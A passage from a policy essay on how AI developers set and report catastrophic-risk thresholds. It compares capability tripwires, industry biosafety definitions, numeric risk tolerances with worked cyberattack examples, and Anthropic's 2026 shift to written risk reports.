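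Anna and Ben also both need accurate tests, for different reasons. If the test wrongly gives a yes for 5 percent of models that lack the capability, Anna would expect to waste about 50 million dollars on false alarms, which is more than the promise is worth to her. Ben would barely notice that cost, but a test that missed one crossing in ten would lose him 180 million. METR said its own argument holds "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Karnofsky doubted that testers could ever completely rule out that a model had reached a tripwire. He conceded that the approach would probably never be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

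### Choosing a tripwire

One way to limit disagreement about $D$ is to choose only capabilities that could do enormous damage, so that people with quite different estimates would still want safeguards. Karnofsky (2024) takes roughly this approach in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a companion to the primer. He looks for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe that costs society more than 100 billion dollars, or a "substantial likelihood" of one that costs more than 10 billion.

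Karnofsky has four other criteria. There must be a plausible account of how the capability could lead to harm. The risk must be one that might require difficult safeguards, since developers can adopt easy ones straight away. The capability must be one that could appear fairly soon. The description must also be specific enough to guide what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that people could actually run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

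These criteria exclude many capabilities, such as helping with fraud. A model that does this might cause many losses at first, but banks would respond with better detection, possibly before the damage became catastrophic. Karnofsky's six candidates are help for novices with chemical and biological weapons, help for state weapons programmes, political and commercial persuasion, two kinds of cyber ability, and the automation of AI research.

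The damage criterion amounts to two points on an exceedance curve, with the probabilities expressed in words rather than numbers. Karnofsky acknowledges that judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance will play a large role. If-then commitments therefore still require people to estimate harm, but they do it when they choose the tripwire rather than for every model. This avoids a great deal of argument, although the estimate can go out of date as defences improve or attackers learn.

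### Agreement without a shared theory

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this kind of settlement an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on the deeper principle. For example, they can accept that a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit makes sense and that it applies to a particular driver without having much of a theory of punishment.

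Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for federal judges. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but no evidence linked small differences in sentence to the amount of crime. The commission abandoned both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences.

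Sunstein says such agreements suit busy people, leave room to change course when new facts appear, and mean that the losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world". On this view, Anna could accept that a model has crossed a threshold without conceding that she was wrong about AI in general. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed the same approach for AI policy, so that researchers worried about present harms could cooperate on selected projects with those worried about the long term.

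Sunstein also warns that agreement on a rule doesn't make it a good rule. A ban on work by people under twenty would be unjust and inefficient even if everyone understood it. A clear threshold set in the wrong place would have the same defect.

Legislators often require a regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave disputes over what that means to an agency. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* resemble such a law more than a speed limit. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. But each company could choose its own thresholds and base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the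 setting in which people use the model.

People welcomed the promise for very different reasons, judging by the reactions in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release announcing it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, one of the signatories, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. Nick Clegg of Meta praised wide access to the technology. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed a commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wanted international "red lines". The promise was a diplomatic achievement because every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, which outsiders could then criticise. It was much less useful for deciding whether a particular model was too dangerous to release.

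### What the biosafety consensus covers

Companies have come closest to a common threshold in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described a "current consensus" in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A model crosses the threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources do. The table paraphrases the members' versions as of May 2025.

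| Company | Who gets the help | What they can do with it | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google | An actor with few resources | Cause mass casualties much more easily | None stated |
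| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor (High) or low-skilled actor (Critical) | Develop and deliver a known threat | None stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 |

The wording is similar, but the same word can refer to people with different levels of skill. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background, much like the person Microsoft calls "medium-skilled".

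The companies agree less about what evidence would show that a model has crossed a threshold. They accept that no single test is enough, and the Forum lists abilities that would be strong signs, such as troubleshooting the formulation of a weapon. But it also says that the right combination of evidence "remains unclear", and that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as significant help. If a model raised novices' success rate in a laboratory from 5% to 15%, members could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold and still be consistent with the consensus.

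There is hardly any agreement on risk. The threshold includes no probability of an attack or number of deaths, which the Forum presents as a practical choice because such figures are hard to estimate reliably. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Forum reported growing consensus about which dangers to cover, but its members still differed in how they assessed likelihood. The Forum also cautions that advice alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because people need laboratories and materials. It says companies should use the biosafety threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards.

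Sunstein's account would predict this sort of consensus. Defenders of thresholds can reasonably be pleased with it, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence that the companies see the danger the same way.

### Something to check and something to build

The most important practical advantage of capability thresholds is that people can test for a capability. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with novices who had no model. Nobody could run that experiment, but a laboratory could replace the weapon with a harmless microbe that is similarly difficult to work with. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat service, see where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

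The easiest tests to run ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that answers badly is unlikely to make a good adviser, so a poor score is good evidence that it is below the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is above. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop giving reassurance as models improved, and Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty in 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research.

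Thresholds also assign duties before anyone needs to act. The Forum argued in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without them, decisions about safety measures may become "more ad hoc". METR wanted each policy to specify which test results would signal danger, which protections the developer would then need, and whether the developer would pause if it couldn't provide them. An advance commitment probably helps most just before a launch, when delay is most expensive and everyone has a reason to find the evidence ambiguous.

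Thresholds also give staff a clear target. A security team told "there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe" still has to work out what to build, whereas a team told "terrorists must not be able to steal this model" knows what it has to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic's statement that several teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards.

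### Is the agreement only apparent?

Signing limits what Anna and Ben can argue about, even if they have agreed only on wording and will resume their argument as soon as a model comes close to the tripwire. Anna can no longer refuse safeguards by arguing that dangerous AI is decades away. She has to argue that the model lacks the specified capability, which is a narrower question that tests can help answer. Similarly, the Sentencing Commission gave judges usable guidelines even though its members never agreed on the purpose of punishment.

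This reply works only to the extent that the threshold is worded precisely. It works fairly well for a tripwire that specifies a person with $50,000, six months and a 10 percent chance of success, but badly for one that relies on "intolerable" or "significant", because people who disagree about the risk can disagree just as much about what those words mean.

People may come to regret a promise that was easy to sign. In the example above, Anna expects the promise to cost her about 20 million dollars: 10 million for tests, plus a 1 percent chance of having to spend a billion on safeguards. She might sign without thinking hard about whether she would pay the billion. If a model then reaches the tripwire, she will have a strong reason to reopen the agreement.

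METR and Karnofsky both accepted that developers might need an exception to their commitments in case less careful rivals rushed ahead. METR's version would let a developer continue in some scenarios if it had exhausted other ways of preventing unacceptable risks from its rivals. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its own work was no longer safe.

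The companies' record so far is mixed. OpenAI halted some training over Astra, as its rules required, but then began to rewrite those rules, and Anthropic had already loosened its commitments in February 2026. Karnofsky described the whole effort as "experimenting and prototyping", so revising the rules doesn't prove bad faith. Still, an agreement gives the public little protection if it holds only until it becomes hard to keep.

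### Which actions it covers

The defence is strongest for safeguards that can wait until a model is near the tripwire and that nearly everyone would then want, such as protecting the weights, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring use. It is weaker when the response to the same capability would have much greater downsides. Karnofsky notes that some risks might justify restrictions on a company's private model without justifying a ban on publishing the weights of similar models, because open publication has large benefits. Two people could agree that a model had reached the tripwire but disagree about that ban.

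If-then commitments also fit some dangers poorly. Karnofsky excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, which he thinks people may handle better by noticing and reacting. A threshold can also describe too narrow a threat. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents working with specialised biological software could make existing methods easier for novices and also help experts create more advanced threats. The 2025 consensus covers only novices, and the Forum's *Publications* list contains no newer brief on biosafety thresholds.

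Preparation is the hardest case for this argument, because it has to start before anyone knows whether a model will reach the tripwire. Karnofsky suggests that companies predict when their models will reach the tripwire and assign staff accordingly. He also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards begin when a model is getting close. But the right staffing and buffer depend on how fast AI is improving, a question people didn't have to settle when they made the commitment.

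## The case for publishing probabilities and sizes of harm

A developer can follow its safety framework without stating how much risk it is taking. Collman, Rogero and Brewer objected to this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published in April 2025. They wrote the essay for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none "make provisions for putting probabilities on anything".

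The usual cycle of threat models, tests and safeguards is enough only if little risk comes from what it fails to cover, such as dangers nobody listed, abilities the tests missed and safeguards that fail. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate how likely each of these failures is and how much risk remains after safeguards.

Small chances of error can add up. Suppose a developer reports that its model has not reached any of five capability thresholds, and each of these results has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one result is wrong. A reader who sees five negative results could easily assume that the chance is much lower.

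Anthropic's policy at the time left out the danger of highly persuasive AI because the company thought people did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance doesn't justify leaving out a risk, though an estimate showing it to be very small would. They also expect people to dispute any numbers companies publish, and say this is much of the reason to publish them, because critics can't correct an estimate they have never seen.

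Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, and they suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the numbers would alarm investors and politicians. The case for publishing estimates does not depend on either belief. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since replaced the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed, but a broader assessment later in 2025 found the same gap.

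### Twelve frameworks and 210 benchmarks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, which develops risk management methods for AI. Some criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. For full marks, a company would have to state its tolerance as a probability and a size of harm, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

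| Company | Overall score | Describes its tolerance in words | Attaches any probability | States probability and severity in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
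| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even the scores of 10 percent are generous. Meta received one for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risks, and OpenAI received one for defining severe harm in numbers, though it gave no probability. xAI similarly mentions more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but does not say how unlikely such harm must be.

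SaferAI has a stake in these results because it promotes the kind of risk management that the criteria reward and helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and they used Anthropic's policy from before its 2026 rewrite. However, the zeros in the last column require little judgement, because anyone can check that the numbers are missing. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall but only 23 percent on setting a risk tolerance, so no company offers a good example of how to set one.

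The tests that developers use often have a similar limitation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that 166 (79 percent) use pass-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the boundaries between severity levels.

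Many of these benchmarks test for biased or toxic answers rather than help with weapons, so the 79 percent figure is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests. But it shows how easily a test score can be mistaken for a measure of risk. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people actually make that kind of request. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of hateful ones. Hateful requests are almost three times as common as self-harm requests in real conversations, so the roughly twofold difference in the test becomes an estimated sixfold difference in everyday use. Calculating risk would also require an estimate of how much harm each answer does.

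### Starting from a limit on harm

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates, and Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use them. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and the company would use those abilities as its capability thresholds. Testers would still check what a model can do, but the company would have a reason for setting each capability threshold where it did.

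This would let a company compare dangers. If it measures both cyber attacks and biological weapons in expected deaths or dollars, it can notice if it tolerates ten times as much risk from one as from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk the analysts found is acceptable.

The limit has to specify which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. A company that applied the combined limit to each danger separately would allow three times as much risk.

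Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating any increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

### Building the estimate

Using a risk threshold requires connecting a model's test results to real-world harm. Anterola and colleagues follow a method that Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI published in 2025. Analysts define a scenario, break it into stages, estimate the risk without AI, choose test scores that indicate the danger, estimate the model's uplift and combine these into an overall estimate.

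In an invented example, criminal groups try ten times a year to shut down a hospital network. They have to get into the network, spread through it and disable its systems. Each percentage below is the chance that an attempt gets through a stage if it got through the earlier ones, so multiplying the percentages gives the chance that the whole attack works.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
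|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 20% | 40% |
| Spreading | 25% | 25% |
| Disabling systems | 40% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 5% |

Some stages have more than one route. With the model's help, the groups might have a 25 percent chance of getting in by tricking an employee and a 20 percent chance of getting in through outdated software. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.80$, or 40 percent. An analyst who counted only one route would underestimate the groups' chance of getting in.

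If 70 percent of successful attacks cost 100 million dollars, 25 percent cost 1 billion and 5 percent cost 20 billion, the average successful attack costs 1.32 billion. The expected harm is then 264 million dollars a year without the model and 660 million with it.

Analysts never know these inputs exactly. They might think that the chance of getting in with the AI model's help is anywhere from 20 percent, the same as without it, to 60 percent. For a real risk model with dozens of uncertain inputs, they would run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from its range, simulates one year, records the cost and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of simulated years above a given cost is one point on the exceedance curve.

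This example is simple enough to calculate directly. If $p$ is the chance that an attack works and $q_x$ is the share of successful attacks that cost more than $x$, the chance of at least one such attack in ten attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one above } x) = 1 - (1 - p\,q_x)^{10}$$

| Cost of the attack | Without the model | With it, best estimate | With it, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than zero | 18% | 40% | 22% to 54% |
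| More than $500 million | 5.8% | 14% | 7% to 20% |
| More than $10 billion | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% to 3.7% |

The best estimate is that the model more than doubles the chance of a $10 billion attack, but it might barely change that chance. A yes-or-no answer about the model's hacking ability could not convey either point.

### Updating it with a new test

Jackson and colleagues propose building such estimates with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Every point has a table of probabilities that depend on the points leading to it. When new evidence arrives about one quantity, the network recalculates the others. Jackson and colleagues apply this to phishing, where attackers use fake messages to steal passwords or money. Their network combines evidence about AI's effect on the messages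 with evidence about defences.

In the hospital example, the analysts might be evenly split on whether the model really helps groups get in. If it does, the groups get in 60 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, 20 percent. They then run a test that a helpful model passes 90 percent of the time and an unhelpful one passes 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it helps:

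$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

The chance of a 10-billion-dollar attack rises from 2.5 to 3.2 percent if the model passes the test and falls to 1.5 percent if it fails. Under a capability threshold, the same test could change the answer from no to yes and trigger every safeguard at once. With a probability estimate, the size of the change depends on how good the test is, so a weak test can't settle the question by itself.

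A network model can also include connections between stages that a simple chain leaves out. For example, groups skilled enough to break into a computer network are probably also better than average at spreading through it. If half of all groups have an 80 percent chance at each of these two stages and the other half have a 20 percent chance, then 34 percent of groups succeed at both. Multiplying the average chances for the two stages, both 50 percent, would give only 25 percent.

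### From the estimate back to a capability threshold

Suppose a regulator allows at most a 2 percent chance a year of an attack on the hospitals that costs more than 10 billion dollars. Under the formula, each attempt can then have at most about a 4 percent chance of success. If the other two stages stay at 25 and 50 percent, groups with the model can get in at most 32 percent of the time. Testers could check this capability threshold without considering the cost of an attack, and the model in the example crosses it on the best estimate.

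The calculation also shows how a capability threshold can depend on a disputed assumption about the worst outcomes. If only 2.5 percent of successful attacks cost more than 10 billion dollars, rather than 5 percent, the same limit would allow groups to get in about 65 percent of the time. The threshold would be twice as high, and the model would be below it even on the most pessimistic estimate. If a company published only the capability threshold, readers would not see the assumption that determined whether the model passed.

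Koessler and colleagues still don't want risk estimates alone to decide whether a company releases a model. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates rely heavily on expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how well society could defend itself. If a release depends on the estimate, the company also has a strong incentive to produce a low one.

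Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that appears too high based on the estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them. They would give the estimates more weight as they become more reliable.

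This is a sensible compromise, but almost all estimates are unreliable today, so a company that may override any estimate that seems unreliable can override the inconvenient ones. The compromise works much better if the company publishes both the estimate and its reason for setting it aside.

### What the sums give for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried this approach on the companies' real cyber thresholds, multiplying attempts, success rate and harm per success to get expected harm. They took their baseline of $500 billion a year and its tenfold range from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who reviewed 27 earlier estimates. Lukosiute and colleagues also scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and used global spending on cyber security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.

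Anterola and colleagues divided the 500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, with each success costing 4 million dollars. They also assumed that the model would lead to 10 percent more attempts and that 60 percent of the extra attempts would succeed, the same share as in its simulated network attacks. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 × 4 million, or 12 billion dollars a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is 67.9 billion.

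The harm also depends on who can use the model. For each way of releasing it, $r$, a multiplier $s_{r,j}$ adjusts the added harm from each kind of attack, $j$:

$$E[H_{\text{AI},r}] = \sum_j s_{r,j}\,E[H_{\text{AI},j}]$$

Public access through the company's service has a multiplier of 1. If anyone can download the model, the multiplier is 2, because people can copy it and remove its protections. If only vetted customers have access, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for state hackers, who could pose as legitimate users.

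| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm a year | If the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the company | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
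| Company staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with 1 billion dollars, a number from American laws on catastrophic AI risk. They acknowledge that the laws refer to a single incident, whereas their figures are yearly totals. The figure for public access is far above 1 billion dollars even with the lowest baseline. On the central estimate, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows to bring the figure below 1 billion.

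They call all these inputs illustrative. They have no source for the multipliers, and they chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to make the total 500 billion. They also didn't run a simulation, so the results are single estimates without a proper range.

The estimate is especially sensitive to the assumption that the 60 percent success rate applies only to the extra attempts, as if criminals already attacking large companies would not use the model. If they did, and their success rate rose from the assumed 50 percent to 60, the added harm from ransomware and similar attacks would be 32 billion dollars rather than 12 billion. On the other hand, Anterola and colleagues ignore the model's usefulness to defenders, who might prevent much of the ordinary fraud that makes up most of the total. Even if defenders prevented three quarters of the harm from phishing, email fraud and other low-skill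 attacks, about 31 billion dollars a year would remain.

A check on the success rate also raises doubts. Multiplying the stage probabilities from Barrett and colleagues' earlier ransomware study gives an 8.4 percent chance that a whole attack succeeds, while the simulated network gives 60 percent for what is meant to be the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues leave this sevenfold gap as an open question.

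### Where the cyber floor comes from

Anterola and colleagues want every company to adopt their lowest cyber threshold, completing the whole simulated network attack, as a common minimum. This minimum doesn't follow from their figures, which imply that a model that never completes the attack would still add about 50 billion dollars of harm a year through phishing and other simple crimes. A minimum based on the 1-billion-dollar mark would have to be much lower.

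Anterola and colleagues base their capability floor on the change from no completions to some, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. So their best-supported result is an ordinary capability threshold. The harm estimates are more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model, where the differences are so large that even estimates from poor inputs are enough to distinguish public access from use by company staff alone. Models have already passed the floor, and Anterola and colleagues now think the more pressing question is where to set the higher levels, such as breaking into hardened targets.

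Their total also hides the kind of disagreement that a pass-fail verdict hides. They assume that the model barely helps with the two worst kinds of attack, those on critical infrastructure and on a whole nation's strategic systems, and these together add only about 10 million dollars a year to the total. Somebody else might think that the extra attempts would succeed 10 percent of the time, as often as existing ones do. That is 50 to 100 times the success rate they assume, but it would raise the total by less than 1 percent. As with Anna and Ben, readers would need the whole curve to see this disagreement about the tail risk.

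### Why there is no floor for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and could not find a floor they could defend. Analysts of cyber crime can check their assumptions against many thousands of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Experts can offer probabilities, but they have no record of attacks to check them against.

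The tests also cover the stages of an attack unevenly. Models already do very well on questions about planning, but an attacker would also need to obtain materials, make a usable weapon and release it. The chances of completing each stage multiply, so even a lot of help with planning adds little if a later stage remains nearly impossible. Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection may not last, because automated laboratories and specialised biological software are making some of the practical stages easier.

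Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. In these trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise.

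Anterola and colleagues describe the floor they would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate the model's uplift at each of the difficult practical stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, the attacker's chance of success had risen by more than a set multiple, perhaps twofold. Meeting this request would be difficult, but researchers can see from it exactly which estimates to collect.

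### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in older industries state their limits in numbers, and Koessler and colleagues compare several. In the British nuclear industry, each plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, British practice is to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Aviation limits, such as the American limit of one in a billion, apply per flight hour instead of per year.

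American nuclear regulators use their safety goals much as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. The goals help them judge whether all plants need a new safety requirement, and operators can then follow the requirement without estimating the risk each time. The goals cover individual risk to people within one mile of a plant and societal risk to people within 50 miles. A limit for AI would probably have to cover the whole world, since companies sell their models almost everywhere.

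These industries agree less on disasters that kill many people at once. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries, and few worked them out from costs and benefits. AI companies therefore have no single standard for catastrophic risk to adopt. But even an arbitrary limit is useful, because outsiders can see it, argue about it and notice if somebody raises it.

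### What a distributional report would contain

A company could publish a risk distribution beside its verdict. The table compares the two kinds of report for the invented model in the hospital example. It draws on what Collman and colleagues want companies to disclose and on the details that Koessler and colleagues say a risk threshold needs. All the figures are invented, including those not in the example.

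| | Threshold report | Distributional report |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | "The model has crossed the cyber threshold" | A 2.5% chance a year of an attack costing over $10 billion, with a range of 1.2% to 3.7% |
| Comparison | Often none, or an earlier set of tools | A 1.0% chance without the model |
| Scope | The ability tested | Attacks on hospitals, over one year, by criminal groups |
| Test results | Scores and the cut-off | Scores, and how far each one moved the estimate |
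| Errors | A general statement that tests have limits | A 10% chance that the test misses a helpful model and a 20% chance of a false alarm |
| Safeguards | Which ones the company will add | The whole curve before and after safeguards, and the chance that they fail |
| Unlisted dangers | Usually nothing | A separate allowance for routes to harm that nobody modelled |
| Disagreement | The final decision | Each expert's estimates, as well as the average |
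| Next model | "Not yet", if the answer is no | The probability that the next version crosses the threshold |
| Acceptable risk | Implied by the threshold | At most a 2% chance a year of an attack costing over $10 billion, with reasons |

The row on disagreement matters most for people like Anna and Ben. Their forecasts of a crossing are 1.5 in a million and 29 percent. If a company averaged them, it would report 14.5 percent, which neither of them believes. If it published both, a regulator would know to find out why they differ before relying on the average.

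The two kinds of report can complement each other. A security team can use the verdict to know when to act, and directors, insurers and regulators need the distribution to judge whether the safeguards are worth their cost and what to prepare for next.

Some of the details could help attackers, particularly those about the stages where a model is most useful. Collman and colleagues accept that companies could show their numbers privately to auditors and regulators, provided those people have the skill to find mistakes and the power to stop dangerous work. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors estimate different stages, to make it harder to aim for a convenient total. The person estimating how often attackers get in would then not know which answer keeps the model under the limit.

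## The case for written risk reports in place of fixed thresholds

A developer can also explain its risks in prose, without using a threshold to determine what it must do next or publishing a probability for every size of harm. Anthropic moved towards this approach in February 2026, in a policy rewrite led by Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had made the case for if-then commitments.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

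In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026) point out that the promise was always conditional, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

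Anthropic removed the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table shows the main changes.

| | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards weren't ready | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
| Filters and security against novices making weapons | Required | Still promised |
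| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | A threshold that required a written case that risks were acceptable | No threshold |
| Regular reporting | A system card (a description of tests and safeguards) for each new model | System cards, plus a report on all models every three to six months |

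The other thresholds remain, but many of the safeguards attached to them are now only recommendations. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, a developer make a "strong argument" that its AI would not make any customer, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough, because one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

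### What goes into a risk report

Each risk report covers every model Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. For each danger, the company must describe how the harm could happen, what its models can do, how they behave and how well its safeguards work. It then assesses the remaining risk, discusses whether a threshold has been crossed, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also disclose where it departed from the practices in its previous report.

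If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must compare itself with those rivals. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A report doesn't have to give a probability, and no finding in it automatically stops a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions.

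### Why thresholds did not create agreement

Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would lead its staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and create more agreement about risk. It believes the first two hopes were largely met. The company built better filters for dangerous requests because its policy required them, and OpenAI and Google adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

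The third mostly failed. Anthropic had planned that if a model crossed a threshold, it would use this as evidence when urging other companies and governments to act. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because its models came close to some of them and nobody could establish whether they had crossed. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure itself, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

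Anthropic says it also rewrote the policy because governments had moved slowly on AI safety and because one company probably couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its next level of safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

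Only the ambiguity is an objection to thresholds themselves. A company with perfectly clear thresholds would still fall behind if it paused and its rivals didn't, and writing a risk report wouldn't slow those rivals down.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which it can't show whether a risk is low or high. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer provide reassurance, as Karnofsky had warned. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

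An invented example shows why an easy test stops being useful. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that 98 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones pass the test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 8 percent. If it passes, the chance is

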